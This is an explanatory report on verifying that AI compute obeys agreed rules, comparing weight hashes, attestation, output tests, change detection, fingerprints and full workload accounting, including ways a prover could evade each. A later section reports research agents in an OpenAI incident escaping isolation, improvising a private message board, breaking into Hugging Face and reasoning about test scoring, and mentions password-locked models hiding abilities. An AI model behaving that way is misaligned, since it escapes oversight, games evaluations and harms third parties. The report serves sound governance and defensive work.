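# Verifying all AI computation when the model running cannot be reliably identified

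## What it means to verify that an AI system is constrained

AI verification means checking whether those who run an AI system keep it within limits that they have agreed to or that the law sets. The prover runs the hardware and claims to comply, and the verifier checks that claim without trusting the prover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In that paper, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that under a treaty each state may hold both roles, trying to demonstrate its own compliance while it checks that of the other states.

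Little of this works without the prover's cooperation. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are computing, so Harack and colleagues expect methods that one state can apply alone to be of limited use. But the prover has good reasons to limit access. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and that companies fear for their trade secrets. Verification therefore has to produce evidence that the prover cannot fake, while revealing nothing beyond the answer to the verifier's question.

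### Models, workloads and rules

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from finished weights and changes the model's behaviour. It can add a skill or remove a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Because weights are data, anyone who has them can copy them and store a modified copy on the same machines as the original.

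All this work runs on accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A workload is any job run on this hardware, including training, inference, evaluation and computing unrelated to AI. Verification proposals concentrate on the chips because chips are physical objects in known buildings, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

Here, a constraint on an AI system is a rule about which model may run, with which safeguards, and for which uses. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of rules that rival states might agree to. Every system would need approval before deployment, even inside the company that built it. A separate list would forbid certain uses, including covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping people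 without clearance do high-risk weapons-related work.

These rules require different evidence. To check which model ran, the verifier needs information about the weights. A safeguard such as a filter, a program that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it, can be switched off without changing the weights, so identifying the model correctly doesn't show whether the filter was on. Forbidden uses show up only in the content of the requests and answers. Cankaya treats the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch, and argues that a system able to catch it would also catch unapproved models and covert training, provided, as a footnote states, that the verifier re-runs workloads to explain the data it has recorded.

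Verifying compliance with a rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could confirm perfect compliance with a technical rule that does little to reduce the danger it was meant to address.

### An example site

The running example is a hypothetical site where a prover operates 10,000 accelerators and a verifier audits them for 30 days. A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, so the audit covers 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. Under the rule being verified, model M may run only with an approved filter, and no modified copy of M may run at all.

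The clause about the filter is a safeguard constraint, and the clause about copies is a model constraint. The rule limits use only by having the filter block certain requests. It lets the prover do unrelated work at the site, such as weather simulation, but the verifier cannot ignore that work, because a job labelled "weather simulation" might be running a modified copy of M.

### Identifying a model and accounting for all work

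Model identification means establishing which known model is in use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) frames the task as testing the claim "this endpoint serves model X", where an endpoint is an address to which customers send requests. The paper's concern is that a provider can advertise one model, serve a cheaper one and keep the difference. It cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, gave outputs statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Some providers substitute a compressed version of the advertised model, and a rule like the one at the example site would have to specify whether a compressed copy counts as modified.

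A verifier can also identify a model by re-running a job. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. The prover hands over inputs and outputs and claims that the outputs were generated under a full specification, which covers the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the settings for randomly choosing each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the random seed. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the same text and scores how well each token fits the specification. A poor fit suggests that the prover used different weights or otherwise departed from the specification.

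Such methods can fail, but suppose the verifier has one that never errs. It re-runs every job the prover has declared at the example site and finds that each one was M with its filter. Suppose also that these jobs account for 7,128,000 of the site's 7,200,000 chip-hours for the month. The remaining 72,000, or 1 per cent, are enough to keep 100 accelerators busy for the whole month, and the verifier doesn't know whether they were idle or used to run a modified copy. A single job can prove that M ran at the site, but proving that no modified copy ran requires accounting for every job, including any that the prover left out of its list.

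Comprehensive workload verification suits a claim of this form. It means checking that all computation on a defined set of hardware is declared, described truthfully and permitted. The two approaches therefore differ more in scope than in technique, and both can include re-running jobs.

The declaration is the prover's statement of what its hardware did. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a verifier that does not trust the declaration and must check that the GPU runs nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the same task from the side of the prover, who tries to show that no undeclared workloads ran on its cluster.

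Completeness and truthfulness need separate checks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation could escape a meter on the power supply, but its answer depends on the assumption that the declared work really ran, which the meter cannot confirm. A prover could declare a month of inference on M, use the electricity for something else, and still produce a plausible total. Re-running the declared jobs tests those jobs but cannot reveal any that were left off the list.

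The rule determines how detailed a declaration must be. Kimpson worked with broad categories (idle, reading prompts, generating text) and looked for training hidden among them. Those categories would be too coarse at the example site. If the prover fine-tuned M somewhere else and only ran the result at the site, "inference" would accurately describe a forbidden job. For this reason, Cankaya rejects summary figures, such as total training computation or the split between training and inference, and wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. The declarations Baker and colleagues have in mind include the weights, the training code, and the data from training and use.

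No prover will simply hand such material to a rival, so the usual solution is a hash commitment. A hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. When a job runs, the prover sends the verifier a hash of the job's record and keeps the record itself. The prover usually mixes random data into the record before hashing it, so that the verifier cannot test guesses about its contents. If the verifier later selects that job, the prover must produce a record that matches the hash. In Cankaya's design, the verifier selects jobs at random and the records go into a secured facility, which releases only a result in an agreed format. A commitment stops the prover from changing its records later, but the prover can still commit to a false record.

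### Four claims that the verifier must check

Baker and colleagues start from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear inspections. They split the verifier's task into showing that declared uses of AI hardware comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses, then divide each part in two, which gives four subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must confirm | A breach in the example |
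|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work happened as declared | The prover logs a job as M with its filter and runs M without it |
| 1.B | The declared work, taken as true, obeys the rule | The prover honestly logs M with a filter that nobody approved |
| 2.A | Known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work | A modified copy runs on accelerators that the log shows as idle |
| 2.B | The prover has no hidden data centre, or large scattered stock of chips, that it could use for violations | A modified copy runs in a building that the verifier does not know about |

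If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. Model identification contributes to 1.A and 1.B for the jobs it examines. Comprehensive workload verification covers 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, but only for the hardware inside its boundary. It does not cover hidden sites, which Cankaya and colleagues set aside, so a prover could pass a faultless audit of the example site while breaking the rule in another building. Nuclear inspection had a similar gap, and the IAEA's member states came to insist on assurance that a country had no undeclared nuclear material, in addition to checks on what it had declared.

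Someone must also decide which chips need verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and require verification of everything above it. The paper's analysis covers AI accelerators but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

Not every claim needs all four subgoals. A prover that only wants to show how it used some of its chips can skip the search for undeclared work. For a broad claim, though, verification is only as strong as the weakest subgoal, because a rational cheat will breach the one where detection is least likely. If the verifier would catch a breach of 1.A, 1.B or 2.B 90% of the time but a breach of 2.A only 20% of the time, its overall chance of catching the prover is close to 20%. Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. Breaching the weakest subgoal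 may be expensive enough to deter the prover, and a prover may spread small violations over several subgoals so that none stands out.

The example site also differs from their framework in scale. They define "large-scale" as what thousands of high-end chips can compute over several months, and they do not promise that their methods will catch anything smaller. A ban on running any modified copy is much stricter, and 100 accelerators for a month fall far below that line. Of the methods they survey, they think devices that copy network traffic and security features built into the chips might detect small deployments. They doubt that power meters and similar sensors could, because a small job falls within their margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers could, because so few people would need to know.

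### The covert adversary

How good the checks must be depends on what kind of cheating the verifier expects. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may break the rules in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a kind in between, which is willing to cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. They thought this described much of the behavior in business, politics and diplomacy.

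"Security Against Covert Adversaries" requires protocols to detect cheating with some probability rather than prevent it. If a strategy would let a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch that party with probability at least ε × p, where ε, the deterrence factor, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Some cheating may still succeed, but the protocols are much more efficient than those that rule cheating out, and designers can trade some of that efficiency for more deterrence. In one of the paper's protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to inspect them. Three copies are enough for ε = 1/2, and ten raise it to about 9/10, with a matching rise in other overhead.

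Cankaya applies the assumption to AI. A prover is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough. If it is twice the gain, the chance must be above 50 per cent. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no audit deters the prover, however good. The chance of detection grows over time, so a 5 per cent chance per day becomes about 79 per cent over the 30 days of the example, provided that each day is an independent trial.

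That proviso is weak because a prover can build a replica of the verification equipment and rehearse in secret until it has a reliable method, and a method that works on the first day may well work on the thirtieth. Cankaya concedes that an attacker can rehearse, but answers that it must still get past every layer of defence at once, each time. Deterrence is also weaker when the cause of a failed check is ambiguous. A record may fail to match its hash because of fraud, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray, and a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. The proposed remedy is to test the system beforehand for typical false alarms and to agree on a procedure of step-by-step disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

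Nuclear safeguards rest on the same reasoning but provide little evidence that it works. The IAEA describes its safeguards as a deterrent because they create a risk of early detection, but adds that this matters in very few cases, if any. The assumption that a risk of detection deters cheating also doesn't cover a prover who is ready to break an agreement openly, or who expects to gain so much that exposure no longer matters. Cankaya does not settle how much covert computing would matter, or whether defeating a treaty would take one hidden training run or several. Until the parties have at least a rough answer, they cannot say what chance of detection is high enough.

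## Identifying the model: methods and how each fails

At the example site, the verifier would naturally start with the easier job of checking whether the model in use is M. It can compare the weights' hash with a registered one, have the hardware sign a statement about what it loaded, test the model's outputs statistically, or look for a fingerprint, meaning a trait that marks M and its descendants. The access these methods need ranges from the weight files to an ordinary customer account. They also differ in what counts as the same model. Changing a single number in M changes its hash, but a good fingerprint survives a round of fine-tuning.

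### Registries of weight hashes

When a regulator or treaty body approves M, someone computes the hash of its weights and enters it in a registry. Later the verifier hashes the weights at the site and looks up the result in the registry. Harack and colleagues describe such a registry as a database in which each model's entry would hold an identifying value (they call it a fingerprint, though a plain hash would serve), the model's creator, its evaluations and their results, and the total computation used to produce it, including the computation behind any earlier models used as inputs. A matching value could prove that the deployed model is the one that evaluators tested. A stricter rule could ban inference with any model whose value is not on record.

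If the hashes match, the hashed file is identical to the registered one. But a prover working on its own machines can hash the approved file and run a different one, so the verifier needs either the weights or a trustworthy device that hashes them on its behalf. The main drawback is the time hashing takes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives figures of several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor and tens of minutes for models close to a terabyte.

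A hash matches only exact copies of a file. Fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) and pruning (deleting some of the weights) all change the file, so each version needs its own registered hash. Spoczynski and Melara describe deployments with thousands of fine-tuned variants of a base model, as well as compressed and regional versions. Unregistered hashes would turn up constantly in such a deployment. An unregistered hash doesn't show how far the file is from M, so a verifier can't use it to distinguish a copy of M with one altered weight from an unrelated model.

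Splitting the weights into pieces helps a little. In a Merkle tree, the verifier hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes together in groups until one value remains. Changing one piece alters only its own hash and the values above it, so the verifier can see which layers changed and doesn't have to process the rest again. But ordinary fine-tuning tends to alter nearly all the weights, so nearly all the hashes would usually change too.

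A modified model can also pass the check. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, which the software applies when the model runs. If the verifier hashes only the main file, M with an adapter matches the registry even though it behaves differently from M alone. Spoczynski and Melara conclude that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them.

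### Attestation of the loaded model

Even a correct hash of a complete model identifies the weights only at the moment of hashing. Usually, a general-purpose processor hashes the weights and then sends them to the memory of the accelerator that runs the model. Anyone who can write to that memory or tamper with the connection can change the weights between the check and their use. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. Slow hashing widens this gap because operators reuse an old result instead of hashing the weights again.

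Attestation is meant to tie the check to the machine that does the work. The chip holds a secret key that its maker can vouch for. It hashes the software that loads at each stage of start-up and signs the results, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide for customers of the AI company Cohere, shows the process in commercial use. Before the customer's software sends a request, it fetches the deployment's public encryption key together with the attestation evidence. It then confirms that:

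- the evidence is authentic, which it checks through AMD or Intel for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU
- the measured software matches an approved list
- the encryption key belongs to the attested machine
- the evidence is recent, either because it contains a random number that the customer's software has just sent or because it comes as a token that expires within minutes.

If any check fails, the software refuses to connect.

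A pass shows that genuine hardware started approved software. Cohere lists measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the programs that serve the model, but does not mention the weights. The check would cover the weights only if they were stored among the measured files or if the approved software hashed them as it loaded them. Unlike the other methods, attestation can cover a safeguard. If M's filter is part of the measured software, removing it changes the measurement. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, says attestation could be used under international agreements to show that a particular model is running with particular safeguards in place.

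Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the accelerator that will run them, so that the weights do not have to move between being checked and being used. They say this cuts the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, though they give no measured timings. Their software can already do the hashing, but they list hardware attestation and protection against tampering as future capabilities. Both depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that would extend the processor's protected area to the accelerator.

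Spoczynski and Melara's design also depends on trusting Intel's processor, the GPU inside the protected area, the root keys and the certificate authorities. It treats the operating system, storage and network as untrusted. Someone who rents a machine and worries about a dishonest host might accept these assumptions, but in AI verification the prover owns the building, the machines and every cable. Security researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can defeat the attestation of current processors. A state may also be unwilling to rely on keys from a chip maker in a rival's jurisdiction. To address physical access, Aarne proposes adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check, but describes today's tools as a patchwork without the precise standards that an agreement could refer to.

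Harack and colleagues propose model fingerprint attestation, a check that depends less on secret keys. The verifier sends a chip a random puzzle that only a chip with at least the declared power, and with M already in memory, could solve in time. They suggest a limit of about 50 milliseconds. Loading a large model takes several seconds or more, so a chip running something else could not load M before the deadline. Even a prover that had broken the keys on all its chips would have to keep equally powerful hardware loaded with M and ready to answer. The verifier would challenge all the declared chips at once, so that none could answer for another, and generate each puzzle just before sending it, so that nobody could prepare. A neutral cluster with a copy of M could check the answers afterwards.

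No such puzzle exists yet, and Harack and colleagues leave its design to future work. It must have no shortcuts and must hardly disturb the chip's normal work. If a puzzle over the whole model takes too long, it could use a random portion of the weights instead. A correct answer would show that M was in memory at that moment, but not that M was answering the customers. A small second model might fit in the memory M leaves free and answer them instead. Very frequent challenges would make this harder, as would a log on each chip of every model it loads.

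### Statistical tests on outputs

A verifier without access to the hardware can still send prompts to a model and study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the pattern for later work. The verifier chooses about 25 prompts, collects some ten answers to each from the endpoint, and collects the same number from a trusted copy of the model with the same sampling settings. It then counts the positions at which two answers to one prompt have the same token. If P is the trusted model, Q is the endpoint and k is that count, the test statistic estimates

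(average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

The result is close to zero if P and Q behave alike, and it grows as they diverge. To set the threshold, the verifier repeats the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the trusted model and takes the value that only 5 per cent of the results exceed, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. The test's median power, the probability that it flags a real difference, was 77.4 per cent across several kinds of altered model. An audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

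Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test also distinguished every pair of entirely different models, but for some pairs within the Llama family it did so only about 75 per cent of the time.

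Later results are less encouraging. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the same test on quantised copies of smaller models and found its power below 20 per cent and usually near 5 per cent, the rate at which it flags honest endpoints. The test became weaker still when the provider sent only some requests to the substitute. The researchers also trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed between about 49 and 52 per cent, no better than chance.

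*API-TAIL*, a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the problem that honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own sampling settings and often add hidden instructions to the prompt. Such choices shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd. The verifier therefore scores every answer separately, using M's weights. For each token it takes the surprisal s, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that M gives the token. It subtracts the surprisal H that M would produce on average at that point, and scales the total by its expected spread:

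z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token, and both sums run over the whole answer. The verifier adjusts one parameter, the sampling temperature, until the scores center on zero, which removes the shift common to all answers. It then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, it simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, takes the 95th percentile of the count under each, and uses the largest of these values.

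The company tested the method on 26 honest endpoints, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The method's ability to detect a substitution depended heavily on the substitute model. The figures below are for endpoints that claim to serve Qwen3.8-27B but send 10 per cent of requests to a substitute.

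| Substitute | Power, fixed settings and short answers | Power, default settings and longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release of the same size, one host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| The same previous release, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Sibling with a mixture-of-experts design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Model from another family (DeepSeek) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row suggests that modified copies are hard to detect. The substitute there is a close relative of the advertised model, and the audit never caught it under ordinary use. Even at 25 per cent substitution, the audit's power was only 0.07. The company's comparison on short answers also included Gao and colleagues' test and another earlier test, which ranks the endpoint's answers against a trusted model's. Neither had any power against 10 per cent substitution, but the company had adapted both tests,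 and no independent party was involved in the comparison.

*KBF* (2026) asks about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, since models differ in which of these they can recall. It caught all 155 substitutions across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. With so few controls, however, a test with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms nearly one time in five. Success against cheaper substitutes also may not carry over to modified copies of the original model, because light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's factual knowledge in place. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates from the text what share of requests goes to another model, rather than only whether any do.

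### Detecting that a model has changed

For small modifications, it works better to compare an endpoint's outputs with its own earlier outputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these values vary between identical requests, the researchers average them over several requests and test whether the averages have changed since the baseline. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.915, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and at GPT-4.1 prices a year of hourly checks cost $0.14 instead of $146. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, every method they tried had difficulty detecting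 LoRA fine-tuning, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then only one token appears. If the verifier took ten samples before the change, the chance that all ten were the token that remains, which would hide the change, is at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem, because an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row in a quarter of cases. The method therefore combines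 five prompts, with three new samples for each.

In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when the change to be detected was a single step of fine-tuning. Tied prompts were found on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight showed lasting changes, and the provider of one of them confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected the endpoint to a different model.

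A change detector needs a baseline from the genuine M. If the endpoint served a modified copy from the first day, the detector would find no change. An alarm may be due to new weights, a new system prompt or a software update, and the verifier must find out which. This monitoring uses few enough resources to run every hour, but it can only flag endpoints for further investigation.

A pass on any output test covers only the samples that the auditor drew. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, therefore warns that a result of "no detectable difference" does not certify faithful service. A provider that can recognise an auditor's traffic may treat it differently from everyone else's. Re-running a job with its recorded random seed, as in *DiFR*, leaves less room for such substitution, but it requires the prover's records. Output tests also need an endpoint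 that will answer the verifier, and there may be none if the prover uses a modified copy of M only internally.

### Fingerprints and what survives

Fingerprinting was developed for disputes over stolen models, where an owner wants to prove that someone else's model descends from theirs. A verifier can compute a fingerprint from the model's existing properties, or the owner can build one in by training the model to give recognisable answers to certain prompts. Checking the first kind usually requires the weights, while checking the second may require only the prompts and an endpoint to send them to.

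*SELF* (2025) computes its fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, numbers that summarise the structure of the weight matrices. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters stayed close to the original by this measure even after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage its performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), however, found that scores from two older weight-based measures fell clearly on some fine-tuned models, while scores from its own method stayed close to 1, a perfect match, on all of them.

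Built-in fingerprints also usually survive fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes an owner's identifier as a string of bits in the model's answers. Nearly all of the identifier's bits were still correct after fine-tuning on three public datasets, and 96 to 100 per cent were correct after the model was quantised to 4 or 8 bits. Heavier pruning did more damage, especially when the researchers removed weights at random from the smallest model, but an error-correcting code could still recover the identifier in most cases. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two datasets. Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, is a more serious threat. *EverTracer* (2025) notes that merging can erase built-in fingerprints, though its own design held up better. Each paper tests its own method, so the figures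 probably show fingerprints at their best.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, is a harder case, and published figures on how often fingerprints survive it are hard to find. The new model has its own weights, often arranged differently, so a fingerprint computed from the old weights has no obvious way to carry over. A built-in fingerprint might carry over if the training data included the telltale answers, but a verifier should not count on that.

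A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning is only partly useful for the rule at the example site, because it gives the same result for M and for the modified copies that the rule forbids. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues point out that fingerprinting methods often try to ignore small variations in a model, while change detection should react to any of them. A prover that built the fingerprint into M also knows which prompts will reveal it and can avoid answering them.

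### Three models behind one endpoint

Suppose the prover at the example site declares that its endpoint serves M with the approved filter. The model behind the endpoint may be M, a lightly fine-tuned version of M, or a smaller model distilled from M. The table shows the result the verifier would probably get from each check in each case.

| Check | M | M, lightly fine-tuned | Smaller model distilled from M |
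|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Match | No match, unless the change is in an adapter that the verifier did not hash | No match |
| Attestation that includes the weights | Match | No match, with the same exception | No match |
| Comparison with M's outputs | Usually no difference | Difference in some audits | Difference in most audits |
| Change since a baseline taken from M | None, barring software updates | Probably detected | Detected |
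| Fingerprint | Match | Match | Probably no match |

The hash and the fingerprint are more useful together. If the hash differs but the fingerprint matches, the verifier has probably found a modified copy of M, which is a breach. If neither matches, the model could be a distillation of M or unrelated to it, and the verifier cannot tell which from these two checks. A distilled model is not literally a copy of M but may have many of M's skills, so the parties would have to agree in advance whether the rule covers it.

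A verifier without access to the weights can audit only the outputs, and repeated audits make a false alarm more likely. If it audits every day for the 30 days with the worst false-alarm rate in *API-TAIL*, 6.9 per cent, and the audits are independent, an honest prover has an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would lower that chance, but it would also make a fine-tuned copy harder to catch. Even at the current threshold, a close relative that answers a tenth of the requests may go unnoticed.

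Even error-free checks on the endpoint would miss a fine-tuned copy that the prover ran for its own staff on the site's 100 unaccounted-for accelerators.

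## Deciding when identification is not enough

Checking everything the hardware does would show what ran on the example site's 100 unaccounted-for accelerators, but it would also give the verifier much more access to the prover's business. The case for escalating to this wider check has four premises:

1. Identifying a model supports claims only about the runs that the verifier examines, which are normally the declared ones.
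2. Some constraints are negative claims about every run, such as "no modified copy of M ran here".
3. The prover has the means and the motive to run something undeclared.
4. An undeclared run could do enough harm to justify the intrusion.

### What would defeat the argument

With today's tools, identification covers only declared runs. If every accelerator kept a log of each model it loaded, and the verifier could trust the log, identification would cover every run and the argument for verifying all computation would fail. Harack and colleagues suggest such a log but are unsure whether anything besides the chip's own secret key could secure it. If only that key can, the log would have the same weakness as attestation.

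Negative claims are hard to prove. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues point out, but it may need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Sometimes the parties can avoid the problem by writing a narrower rule. A customer who pays for M only needs to know that M answers the customer's own requests, which is a positive claim about particular runs. Narrowing the example site's ban on modified copies to the public endpoint would not work, because the prover could then run such copies internally.

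A prover with spare accelerators and a usable copy of the weights could cheat, but it may have no reason to if detection is likely and the penalty is high. There may also be no foreign prover to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a future in which export controls on chips and very strong security around weights preserve the United States' lead. The US government could then control the most advanced development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, without international verification.

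Whether the harm is large enough is partly a political judgement, and states have judged this differently for different weapons. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations unlikely to threaten their security seriously, and partly because effective checks would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

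The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let H be the harm from an undeclared run, p the chance of one under identification alone, q the chance under comprehensive verification, and C the full cost of escalating, including any secrets it exposes. Escalation is worthwhile if

(p − q) × H > C.

If verifying all computation would lower the chance of harm from p = 5 per cent to q = 1 per cent, the harm must be more than 25 times the cost to justify it. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but serious harm is not enough by itself, because the benefit also depends on how much verification lowers the chance of that harm. If the prover could move the forbidden work to a hidden building, q would be close to p and verification would achieve little.

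Even if all four premises are true, they show only that identification leaves a dangerous gap. They justify verifying all AI computation only if no less intrusive measure would close that gap.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The premise about motive does not cover things a model does that its operator neither intended nor noticed. In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. In many of the tasks, it meant to keep the agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task) off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know that the agents had improvised a message board or what their communication meant.

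OpenAI then resumed its tests of the models' hacking skills, during which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a conference talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how the company found out. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

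OpenAI set up these tests itself and had no apparent reason to doubt which models it was testing. A hash check would presumably have confirmed their identity throughout. The main remedies it announced were stricter isolation, tighter control of access to weights, alignment requirements throughout a model's development, and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning, rather than better identification.

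This is a reason to examine what jobs do, but it is not evidence that provers lie. An audit of chip-hours alone would not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI could truthfully have recorded every hour as an evaluation. The error was in describing the agents as isolated, which the people in charge believed they were. To find it, a verifier would have had to compare that description with a record of what the machines sent to one another and to the outside world. Some of the activity took place on other companies' machines, which an audit of OpenAI's hardware would not cover.

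### Questions to ask before escalating

**Does the rule concern the model or its use?** Identifying the model at least produces the right kind of evidence for a rule about the model alone, but not for a rule about use. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that finds security flaws. The same request and answer may be legitimate if the user is a security researcher and a violation if the user is a criminal. The verifier would need evidence of who made the request as well as what the exchange contained, and even a complete record of the computation might not show who made it. If the rule covers a single public service, the verifier can check that service's records without checking the rest of the site. A small sample may not be enough, though, because even a little use could help someone build a biological or cyber weapon.

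**Can the prover copy or change the weights unseen?** Fine-tuning takes so little computing power that Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely. If M can be downloaded, the verifier must assume that modified copies exist and check only whether they ran on the hardware in question. If a third party controls every usable copy, a successful identity check is much more informative.

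**Does the evidence depend on hardware that the verifier trusts?** A customer who rents machines may trust the chip maker, but Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A verifier that distrusts the hardware gains little from more of its signed statements and needs evidence from outside the chip.

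**Could the model behave differently under test?** Approval of M usually rests on evaluations, so identifying M is useful only if those evaluations predict how it behaves in service. Harack and colleagues mention password-locked models, which hide an ability until they receive a particular input. The agents in the OpenAI incident reasoned explicitly about how the test would score them, though they got the scoring rules wrong. If M might behave differently in service, the verifier has a reason to examine real use even when it fully trusts the prover. Better evaluations might also solve the problem without wider access to the site.

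**How much undeclared computation would matter?** Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 per cent of a prover's hardware and ask how much the verifier should worry about the rest. Their answer is that it depends on the purpose of the agreement. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument that a data centre would make. It would account for enough of its chips' activity to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. If T is the total, V the part that the verifier has confirmed, and W the smallest amount that would make a violation possible, the prover must show that

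T − V < W.

At the example site, T − V is 72,000 chip-hours. A modified copy of M that needs eight accelerators would use 8 × 720 = 5,760 chip-hours in a month, so the gap is large enough to run 12 such copies all month. If the rule instead bans only training runs of at least 3.6 million chip-hours (5,000 accelerators working for a month), the same gap is 2 per cent of that threshold, and one site would need 50 months to reach it.

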